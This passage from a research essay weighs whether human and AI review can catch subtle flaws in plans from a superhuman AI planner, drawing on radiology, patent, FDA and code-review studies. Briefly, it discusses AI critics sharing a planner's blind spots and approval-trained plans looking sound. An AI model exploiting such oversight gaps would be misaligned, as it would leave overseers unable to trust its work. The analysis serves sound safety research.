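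Analysts use judgement to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or place, and when the people involved are similar in training, status and responsibility. In Bell and Swain's example of an emergency, two operators remain in a control room, and one of them mostly directs a third by telephone. Bell and Swain therefore assume high dependence and expect that operator to catch about half of the errors made by the other operator in the room. They assume low to moderate dependence between the operators and their shift supervisor, so under these assumptions a supervisor is a better check than a second operator.

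The handbook's weights deserve less trust than their long use suggests. Yang and Park point out that the weights had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have applied them unchanged for over forty years even though the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Yang and Park's first estimates come from student operators on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the weight on certain failure ranged from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above the handbook's 14% for moderate dependence.

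These estimates are only weak evidence that the handbook underestimates dependence, because each rests on just one or two trials in which the student failed both actions. Yang and Park also probably inflated the estimates by assuming a *k* of 0.1%, when the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. The pairs are steps in operating a reactor, which may not behave like one person checking another's work. The figures of 2.3% and 5.5% are therefore best read as illustrations of how much a second checker's value falls when people tend to fail together.

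### Why more time may not help

A reviewer given extra time may miss the same errors again, because the same person is doing both checks. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking his own tax return. If he immediately adds up a column of figures again in the same order, they assume high dependence between the two attempts. If he adds from the bottom up instead, they assume low dependence, but not zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and may misread it again.

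If he waits 24 hours and starts afresh, he will probably have forgotten the calculations, so they treat his second attempt at the arithmetic as independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again, so they assume high or complete dependence for that error. On this view, a longer review catches slips but is much less effective against misunderstandings. Many subtle flaws in a plan would be misunderstandings, such as a wrong belief about how a market will respond.

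Their example of a technician calibrating three instrument settings is similar. He has set up his test equipment wrongly, so every setting appears to need adjustment. They assume that he adjusts the first without suspicion and has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the second. If he does not, they assume that he adjusts the third without suspicion too, so the third setting adds nothing to his chance of noticing the problem. These assumptions are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but they fit Braz and colleagues' study, where a second look seldom helped people who had missed the quantity check.

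### Different reviewers and new methods

Optimists can accept most of this and reply that a sensible institution would not hire twenty reviewers with the same skills. In the mixture, about 23 of the 30 hard flaws remain after five people have read the plan. A specialist with a 50% chance of finding each of those 23 would find about 12, nearly as many flaws as the next fifteen ordinary reviewers would find together.

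Well-chosen reviewers can even find more flaws than independent ones. Suppose half of a plan's flaws are financial and half are technical. One reviewer finds every financial flaw and no technical ones, and a colleague does the reverse. Two independent reviewers who each found 50% of the flaws would together find 75% on average, but these two find all of them. The variance formula does not apply to them because they find different flaws hard.

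A new method can also reveal flaws that no reader would find. The 20 flaws in the mixture counted as impossible to find are impossible only for people who read the plan in the usual way. If a simulation exposed half of them, the ceiling would rise from 80 to 90. The history of the aether supports the optimists, since an experiment and a new theory ended an error that expert opinion had left in place for decades. Swain and Guttmann's advice to add the column in the other direction is a small example of changing the method, and following it takes almost no extra effort.

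Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a hard judgement into parts is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how far this holds for AI safety research.

So the sceptical case is strong against adding more of the same kind of review, but much weaker against changing the reviewers or their methods. Sceptics can still point out that an institution has to know which specialist or test it needs, and reviewers who share a blind spot don't know where it is. AI critics may not solve this problem. As Bowkis and colleagues note, AI systems built with the same data and training processes tend to make related errors, so a critic trained like the planner may accept the planner's mistakes. Drexler calls for diverse training to prevent this, but the diversity would have to cover whatever the planner gets wrong, which nobody may know.

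Reviewers may also depend on the planner for their information. In another version of the tax example, a client submits believable but incorrect expense records to a firm. Swain and Guttmann assume the firm depends completely on the client and has no way to check the records. Assigning more accountants would not help, but one who could see the client's bank statements might find the error quickly.

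### What would count as evidence for each side

Researchers could learn a lot by publishing which flaws each reviewer found, not just how many. Two reviewers who each find about 32 of 100 flaws should have about 10 in common if all flaws are equally hard to find, and about 18 in the mixture. The larger the overlap, the more it would favour the sceptics over the optimists, particularly if it persisted among reviewers with different training.

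Counting the flaws that larger teams find can overstate the share that a small team catches, because nobody can count the flaws that everyone missed. Suppose twenty people review the plan with the mixed flaws and find 69. A researcher who took 69 as the total would conclude that a team of five, which finds 56, catches 81% of the flaws, close to the 85% in Nielsen's five-user rule. The plan actually has 100 flaws, so the team catches 56%.

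One solution is to plant the flaws, so that the researchers know how many there are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. They also suggest tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot. Researchers can then use the expert's answers as the ground truth and test what helps non-experts get closer to them. If larger teams or longer reviews brought the non-experts close to the expert's answers, that would be good evidence for the optimists. If their detection rate levelled off early and rose only when they got a new tool, the sceptics would be right about extra people and time, and the optimists about tools.

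People can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of or that they can prompt an AI system to produce, while records of real failures include flaws that nobody imagined. If a later reader found a flaw in those records by ordinary inspection, a larger or longer review might have caught it before approval. If careful readers missed it until something broke, more readers would probably not have helped.

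## Whether the same reviewers do better at work than in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely compare how well people review at work and in an experiment, because at work nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Breast-cancer screening is a partial exception. Radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. Researchers can then give the same radiologists the same images in an experiment.

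### Better results in the clinic

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read two sets of mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist had already read one set in the clinic, and the other was new to all nine. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening does. Judged by their recommendations, the radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035), and their clinic results varied less from person to person (P < .01).

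Optimists about institutions would expect this difference. The p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it does not measure its size.

The clinic also had better equipment. According to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' study had computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps interpret the images, only in the clinic. In an earlier study that also found a higher detection rate in the clinic, the radiologists had ultrasound and magnified images only there. Institutions do have such tools, so the comparison is still relevant, but it can't show that people are more careful at work.

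Radiologists at work can often look at a woman's earlier mammograms too. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023), in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?*, reviewed 15 studies of whether this helps. Averaged across the studies that reported each measure, detection rates were 73.3% with the earlier images and 75.8% without them, while false alarm rates were 19.9% with them and 31.4% without. Earlier images seem to help radiologists clear healthy women more than they help them find cancers. An institution with good records of past plans might see the same pattern. It could still benefit indirectly, because reviewers who raise fewer false alarms have room to query more doubtful cases.

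Soh and colleagues tried to remove these differences. Ten expert readers in an Australian screening programme each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported over the previous five years. They had no time limit, and in two of the three test conditions they had the same earlier images as in the clinic. Neither detection rates nor false alarm rates differed significantly between the clinic and the test. A few readers had significantly higher overall accuracy scores in the test, and none had significantly lower ones. With the earlier images available, readers agreed with their own clinical reports almost as closely as a second group agreed with its own earlier answers when it repeated the same test.

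The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases may explain the higher scores. For each reader, they aimed to include 10 cancers that the reader had caught and 10 that the reader had missed but a colleague had caught. This fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50%, probably well below these readers' normal rate. Some of the misses will have been bad luck, so a second reading would tend to raise the score even if nothing else changed. A set made up mostly of cancers that the clinic had caught would bias the comparison in the clinic's favor. If Gur and colleagues used such sets, part of the clinic's advantage in their study came from the selection.

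Results for groups may also hide a lot about individuals. Miglioretti et al. describe a study of 27 American radiologists in which those who raised few false alarms at work also tended to raise few in a test, but there was no such link for detection rates. An institution that picked reviewers by their detection rates in a short test might therefore miss the people who find the most flaws on the job.

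### Cancers slipped into the normal workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this selection problem by choosing their cases before either of the readings they compared. A radiologist on the team picked 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months, the researchers added them under fictitious names to the ordinary workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists learned that a case had been planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none said they had recognised one before then.

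Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

| | Normal work | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Readers per case | 1 of 14 | 6 |
| Reading period | Nine months, among ordinary cases | About three hours |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on healthy cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The test-session figures exclude any case that a radiologist had already seen during the first phase, but Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they included those cases.

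At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. All 15 could therefore be found, unlike the 20 flaws in the sceptics' example, which nobody could find. But Evans and colleagues included only cancers that were visible at least in hindsight, so their study cannot show how many cancers are undetectable on a mammogram.

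The 30% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 44%, which is still above 12%. The researchers also deliberately included some images that an earlier reader had passed as healthy, so 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in laboratory searches even when people can look at each image for as long as they want. Evans and colleagues describe it mainly as a change of threshold. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

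A higher threshold for flagging can be sensible. Suppose radiologists read 10,000 mammograms, of which 1% show cancer. If they read them as they did in the test session instead of as they do at work, they would find 88 cancers instead of 70 but raise 693 more false alarms, about 39 for each extra cancer. If half of the mammograms showed cancer, the same change would find 900 more cancers and raise only 350 more false alarms. People who adapt to what they usually see will therefore flag less at work than in a test full of cancers. Evans and colleagues point out that this habit suits most of life but may not suit medical screening, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm.

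A change of threshold may not explain the whole gap. In the standard model, each image produces some level of suspicion, and the reader flags it if that level passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for cancers and another for healthy cases. It is higher on average for cancers, but the curves overlap. In the clinic, readers found 70% of cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases, which implies that the curves' centres are 1.37 standard deviations apart. If readers had only lowered their threshold until they found 88% of the cancers, they would have raised false alarms on about 42% of the healthy cases. The false-alarm rate in the test session was 27%, so they seem to have distinguished cancers from healthy cases better there, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly.

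The study is too small to settle this. The clinic's false alarm rate is based on 10 flags among 50 healthy cases, and the true rate could be as low as 11%. If it were, a change in the reviewers' threshold for flagging a case would alone explain nearly all of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They could not raise the share of cancers in the clinic to 50% without the radiologists noticing, and a laboratory session with 1% prevalence would have needed thousands of healthy cases. They think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in performance, since radiologists should care more about patients who appear real. But people who know that researchers will score every answer may concentrate harder for three hours than they can over months of routine work. Whether the cause is prevalence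 or concentration, a review experiment can overstate what the same people find at work.

Flaws were common in the experiments described earlier. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the models were right only about half the time, and the evaluators could have learned from their ten practice items that wrong answers were common. In Braz and colleagues' study, each participant reviewed a single code change, which contained a planted vulnerability. One change was too few for them to learn that flaws were common, but people who join a study of code review probably expect to find something. If the prevalence effect applies to code and arguments as it does to mammograms, the same people would miss a larger share of the flaws when most of the work they review is sound.

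### Few flaws and a heavy workload

This suggests a third position, that experiments overstate what institutions catch. Participants in an experiment know that someone is checking them, see many flawed items, and have nothing else to do during the session. Reviewers at work see few flaws and have a queue of other tasks, which their employers may reward them for clearing. If these pressures outweigh the benefit of more time, colleagues and tools, institutions will catch a smaller share of flaws than participants in experiments do.

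*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documented such pressures at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

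Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
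|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so this does not prove that they paid less attention. But it would be surprising if twice the load, with longer changes, had no effect on how carefully they read.

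He and colleagues measured the time from the first human review of each change until someone merged or closed it; they could not measure how long reviewers spent reading it. By this measure, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Much of that time may be waiting. Elapsed time is also a poor guide to effort because AI-authored changes take longer in some settings and less time in others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged AI-generated pull requests slightly faster on average than human ones, even though those from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments.

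The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

The revert rate may mean that the lost human review had been catching little of importance, or that automated review and testing made up for it. In support of this, authors were not disproportionately likely to follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes. Within a week of these changes, they opened a fix in the same part of the company's code 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also added a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem mainly to have been busier.

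The other reading is that reverts only record flaws that somebody notices, and fewer people were now looking. A subtle flaw can stay in a program for years, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. Fast growth also lowers the revert rate, because reverts of changes from earlier, quieter months are divided by a larger current total. Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes addressed old flaws or new ones.

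He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the results support little more than that. The revert rate is evidence against reviewers suddenly letting through large numbers of obvious, damaging flaws. It provides almost no evidence about subtle flaws, because nobody knows how many the code contained. The study therefore supports the third position's premise that reviewers at work can face far more volume than participants in an experiment, but it does not show that their detection rate fell.

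This was one company, unusually keen on AI, which had made merged changes its measure of success. Wider data suggest that human review is declining elsewhere too, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. A group the paper calls fleet operators had a much lower review rate, with a median of 40% in projects active throughout the period. But the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain most of the gap between them and everyone else.

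### How both radiology results can be true

The radiologists in both studies took a test with many more cancers than they saw at work, so the prevalence effect should have raised their detection rates in the test. In Gur and colleagues' study, the clinic had software that the laboratory lacked, which could have outweighed this effect, and the choice of cases may also have favored the clinic. In Evans and colleagues' study, the planted cases carried the same software markings in both settings, so the clinic had no such advantage. This suggests that people do better at work only when their tools help more than rarity and routine hurt. Soh and colleagues' results fit this account. Their study gave readers matching information and a test with about 10% cancers, and it found little difference either way.

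The result in the clinic thus depends on what the institution provides and how the work reaches its reviewers. A company that gives reviewers good tools and a manageable queue might catch a larger share of flaws than its reviewers did in an experiment, while one that doubles the queue might catch a smaller share. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely using planted cases in quality control. An institution that reviews AI-written plans could likewise plant known flaws to measure its detection rate at work instead of inferring it from an experiment.

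Neither radiology study fully tested institutional review. In Evans and colleagues' test session, readers spent less than two minutes on each case, and even in the clinic one person judged each planted case alone. Some screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, but that is still a different job from a team spending three weeks on one plan. The studies can show how routine affects a quick judgement, but not what a long investigation would find.

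Mammograms are also easier to study than plans. Radiologists know what cancers tend to look like, and the readers in Soh and colleagues' main study examined a median of 6,000 cases a year. A biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious mass is cancer. Nobody has comparable experience with the plans of a superhuman planner, and there may be no equivalent test for them. Training on human approval might also make flawed plans look sound, while no similar process has made tumours look healthy.

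The strength of the prevalence effect would depend on how many plans an institution reviews. A government that examines one momentous plan a year may be as suspicious of it as the radiologists were in the test session. If it receives hundreds of plans a month and nearly all turn out well, its reviewers will come to expect sound plans and be more likely to approve a flawed one.

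## What more time adds

Of the conditions missing from short review experiments, time is the easiest for an institution to supply. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three or ten minutes per item, while a ministry could give its staff a month. Whether the extra time would help depends on why reviewers miss flaws, and the debate often treats two different reasons as one. Some reviewers run out of time and need more of it. Others finish reading and see nothing wrong, and they may gain little from another week.

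A simple model shows why a short experiment cannot separate them. Suppose reviewers could eventually find a share *c* of the flaws, and that they find these at a steady rate, so that after *t* minutes they have found:

*c* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

*T* is the time a group needs to find 63% of the flaws it will ever find. One hypothetical group could find every flaw but works slowly (*T* is 13.4 minutes). A second hypothetical group works fast (*T* is 1.9 minutes) but could only ever find a quarter of the flaws.

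| Time allowed | Slow group, able to find every flaw | Fast group, able to find a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 52% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 25% |
| 1 week | 100% | 25% |

A three-minute experiment can't distinguish reviewers who would do much better with an extra hour from those who would barely improve. To predict what an institution would gain from more time, we need evidence from people with little time and people with plenty.

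### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence on rushing comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. One examiner does most of the work on each application, searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and deciding whether the invention is new and not obvious. An application can take years to get through the office, but the examiner spends an average of only about 19 hours on it. The office allots examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade.

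Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), used these promotions as a natural experiment. They collected 1.4 million applications that the office decided by July 2012 and followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers. They compared each examiner with her own earlier record, which removes differences between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received easier applications.

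| Pay grade | Hours per application in artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after controlling for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

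Examiners of simple tools get less than half as many hours, but their hours shrink in the same proportion. The office granted 68% of all applications in the sample, so halving the time raised the grant rate by roughly 15% to 28% of its usual level.

The errors probably ran towards approval because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state grounds for refusing it. With fewer hours, examiners searched less and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take the longest to prepare, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. An institution that approves plans unless somebody objects would share this weakness. If it required a case for approval instead, a shortage of time would be more likely to cause delays and unnecessary rejections.

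A higher grant rate does not by itself show error, since examiners with more time might have been refusing good applications. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions also submitted to the patent offices in Europe and Japan, which have similar requirements but spend more on each application. After promotions cut examiners' hours, the inventions they approved were less likely to be granted patents at the other two offices. This supports the view that the extra patents were of below-average quality. It does not show that each one was invalid, because the foreign offices also make mistakes and many applicants never file abroad.

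The last two promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which could raise grant rates by itself. But most of the rise came before those promotions (14.8 of the 18.6 points, or 6.6 of the 10.3 after controlling for experience).

These data are less clear on whether each extra hour matters less as hours accumulate. After controlling for experience, the grant rate for artificial intelligence applications is about 0.9 points lower with each extra hour between 23.4 and 27.5 hours, and about 0.4 points lower with each extra hour between 27.5 and 45.1. That looks like diminishing returns, but the closer supervision of lower grades could also explain it. Without the control, the figures are 0.9 and 0.8, so the decline is nearly linear. Neither analysis shows a point at which more hours stopped mattering.

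Frakes and Wasserman have also argued that doubling examination times would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points, as IPWatchdog reported in *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Doubling would give senior examiners back the hours they once had, but the estimate is an extrapolation for junior examiners, since one with 45 hours would get 90, more than anyone in the table had.

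### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The second natural experiment concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has large specialist staffs and spends months reviewing each drug. It can still run short of time at the end of a review. Under a 1992 law, the agency collects fees from drug companies and in return aims to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. By 2008 the deadline was ten months for most drugs and six for priority drugs.

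Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before their deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The figure for other drugs was 3%.

FDA officials said they could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that Carpenter admitted the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. In his corrected analysis of approvals from 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe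 problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so small disagreements about the records matter. If four of the 13 had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently, since the study put only 28% of drugs in that category.

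Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues later extended the analysis to 337 drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They showed that the deadlines changed when the agency acted. Once the deadlines were in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, a peak that had not existed before. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and more safety alerts. Companies were not significantly more likely to discontinue particular forms of these drugs, such as a given tablet or injection.

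The FDA's side rejected this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Confounding is a serious concern because nobody assigns approval dates at random. Drugs with worrying trial results may take longer to assess, and so reach the deadline more often, even if the deadline does no harm.

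Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This doesn't settle the argument about the FDA's formal deadlines, but it makes it more plausible that rushing matters. The patent evidence is still much stronger, because it compares the same people handling randomly assigned work.

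Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines cut short the final deliberations, when the agency and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If the deadline effect is real, reviewers may have noticed the dangers but had too little time to get adequate warnings onto the labels.

### Half an hour per question and the whole web

Patent examiners have the right training but too little time. In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested people with the opposite problem when they built GPQA, a set of very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. They paid specialists to write questions that a web search would not answer, then gave the questions to other experts in the same field and to highly skilled people from other fields. The people from other fields could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

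The outsiders answered 34% of the questions correctly and the experts 65%, figures that Artificial Analysis repeats on its *All evaluations* page. Random guessing would get 25% right. If people guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the outsiders worked out 12% of the answers and the experts 53%.

The outsiders had half an hour for each answer, ten times what Wen and colleagues allowed, and could look up anything they liked. They still scored much closer to chance than to the experts. Having no time limit was also not enough for the evaluators who checked a model's summaries.

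The questions exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because Rein and colleagues tried to collect ones that outsiders could not look up. GPQA shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are in the work an institution reviews. It also has no condition with less time, so it cannot show how much the half hour added. The outsiders might have done as badly, or only slightly worse, in five minutes.

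AI models have since outscored both groups. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model results, lists a top score of 96.4% on the hardest 198 questions. Rein and colleagues measured the two human figures on a larger set, so the comparison is rough, but the models' lead is wide. An institution could now ask a model for help with such questions, but the finding about people still holds because it concerns what they could work out for themselves.

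### AI reviewers told to work harder

Testing one person on the same flaw with three different amounts of time is difficult because she remembers the earlier attempts. This is easier with AI reviewers, because developers can set how much work a model does before it answers, and each review starts afresh.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied wrong programs that look right. It used 90 patches, or proposed changes, that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to a stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels. Three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. They could read and run the code and write their own tests, but had no internet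 access.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved, of 55 | Flaw described and patch rejected | Flaw described but patch approved | False alarms, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 12 | 11 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 21 | 12 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 22 | 14 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 13 | 12 | 2 | $0.023 |
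| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 18 | 9 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 22 | 12 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 9 | 12 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 12 | 13 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 17 | 16 | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort reduced false approvals in every model and rarely added many false alarms. Moving from low to medium effort helped Opus catch 11 more wrong patches, at about $0.41 each, while moving from medium to high caught only one more, for $2.30. The smaller models were still improving at high effort, where Sonnet caught six more wrong patches than at medium and Haiku caught seven more. Only the Opus comparison followed a publicly registered plan, and Sonnet's improvement from low to high narrowly missed statistical significance.

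Reviewers did not catch much more than half of the wrong patches at any setting. In a separate analysis, which patch was being reviewed explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the model and effort setting explained 5%. Sceptics would expect this if some flaws are much harder to catch than others. Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort and changed none of its verdicts, though with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

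The reviewers often described a flaw in their written feedback but still approved the patch. This happened in 111 of the 290 false approvals across all nine settings. At high effort, Opus described the flaw in 36 of the 55 wrong patches but rejected only 22 of those 36. Its detection rate was therefore about 65% counting every patch whose flaw it described, and 40% counting only those it also rejected.

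Some of these approvals may have been correct. The stricter tests came from the official fix for each problem, and they sometimes checked behaviour that the original report never asked for. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether the report required the tested behaviour for each of the 55 wrong patches. It concluded that the report clearly required it in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. Without those 32, no model shows a clear benefit from high effort over low by the study's own standard, but with 23 patches left, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

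Language models also decided which reviews described the flaw, and no person checked their decisions. Two of the three researchers are involved with a tool that uses AI reviewers of this kind, though the results do little to promote it.

The percentages and costs should not be applied to people. The typical review took less than a minute in every setting, and "effort" covers the amount of text, reasoning and tool use, which need not correspond to hours of human attention. Two results seem more likely to carry over. Extra work may stop helping some reviewers much sooner than others, so an institution could not set one time limit that suits everyone. A reviewer may also find a flaw but decide it doesn't matter, in which case better judgement or a clearer standard would help her more than more time.

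Institutions can act on dismissed concerns. Rejecting every patch whose review raised a specific functional concern would have cut false approvals from 290 to 127. But Shen and colleagues analysed the feedback on approved patches only where the patch was wrong, so nobody knows how many good patches this rule would have rejected. It might be more practical to send each concern to someone who has not already decided to approve the work.

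### Where the gains flatten

These results suggest that the detection rate rises steeply with time while reviewers are too rushed to use what they know, then levels off at a point that depends on how well they understand the work. Pang and colleagues' slow readers could answer most of the questions that hurried readers could not, because the passage contained what they needed and they could understand it. GPQA's outsiders were also unhurried and had far more information available, but they were much less able to use it.

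How much an institution gains from longer reviews depends on the kind of flaw it faces. A government might find many of the mistakes in an economic plan by giving competent staff enough time to check the sources and the arithmetic. But if a superhuman planner has made a subtle error in reasoning that the staff cannot follow, more time may help little after the first day.

None of these studies measured what people achieve when they spend weeks on one subtle flaw. The patent examiners had tens of hours, but Frakes and Wasserman could observe only their decisions and not the flaws they found. The FDA's reviewers had months, but no one can list the dangers they could have found at the time, and some flaws are discovered only after years.

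The simple model at the start treats *c*, the share of flaws that reviewers could ever find, as fixed, but reviewers with weeks rather than hours may also be able to raise it by studying the subject or devising an experiment. A physicist cannot learn enough organic chemistry in half an hour to answer a hard question about it, but she might in a year. It is unknown how much the extra time would help with a plan that no human expert understands.

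## What more reviewers add

An institution can also put more people on a review. A second reviewer helps both in the optimists' model, where every flaw is equally hard to find, and in the sceptics' model, where some flaws are easy to find, some hard and some impossible. The models differ on how much the next few reviewers add. In the optimists' example, four people find 78 of 100 flaws, about 50% more than two people find. In the sceptics' mixture, four people find 54, only about 20% more than two.

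Two reviewers' finds should also overlap about twice as much in the mixture model as in the other. Neither model accounts for colleagues talking to each other, which could help or hurt.

### Thirty developers and seven security holes

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application and look for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, and none of the developers found all seven.

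None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, but this could easily happen even if developers typically found more than half of them. If each developer had a 60% chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, fewer than 3% of developers would find all seven, and there would be a 43% chance that none of the 30 did. The result makes a detection rate of 80% very unlikely, but it is compatible with a wide range of lower rates. It also fits both models, because it only describes individuals: two people who each found four vulnerabilities could have covered all seven between them.

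More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so an institution that adds its most senior people to a review may gain less than it expects. Specialists, however, did much better than non-specialists in Nielsen and Landauer's usability data. Years of general experience probably don't make up for not knowing the particular kind of flaw.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between good and bad reviewers may therefore be how willing they are to raise an objection, as with the radiologists who changed their threshold. A manager who picks the reviewers who find the most vulnerabilities will tend to get more false alarms too.

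### One, two or four reviewers on a commercial project

Few randomised experiments have tested team size on real work, because few companies will let researchers decide who reviews their product. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, persuaded a project at Lucent Technologies to let them do so for 18 months. The developers were building a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, for a telephone switching system. Each time a piece of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers and drew them from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

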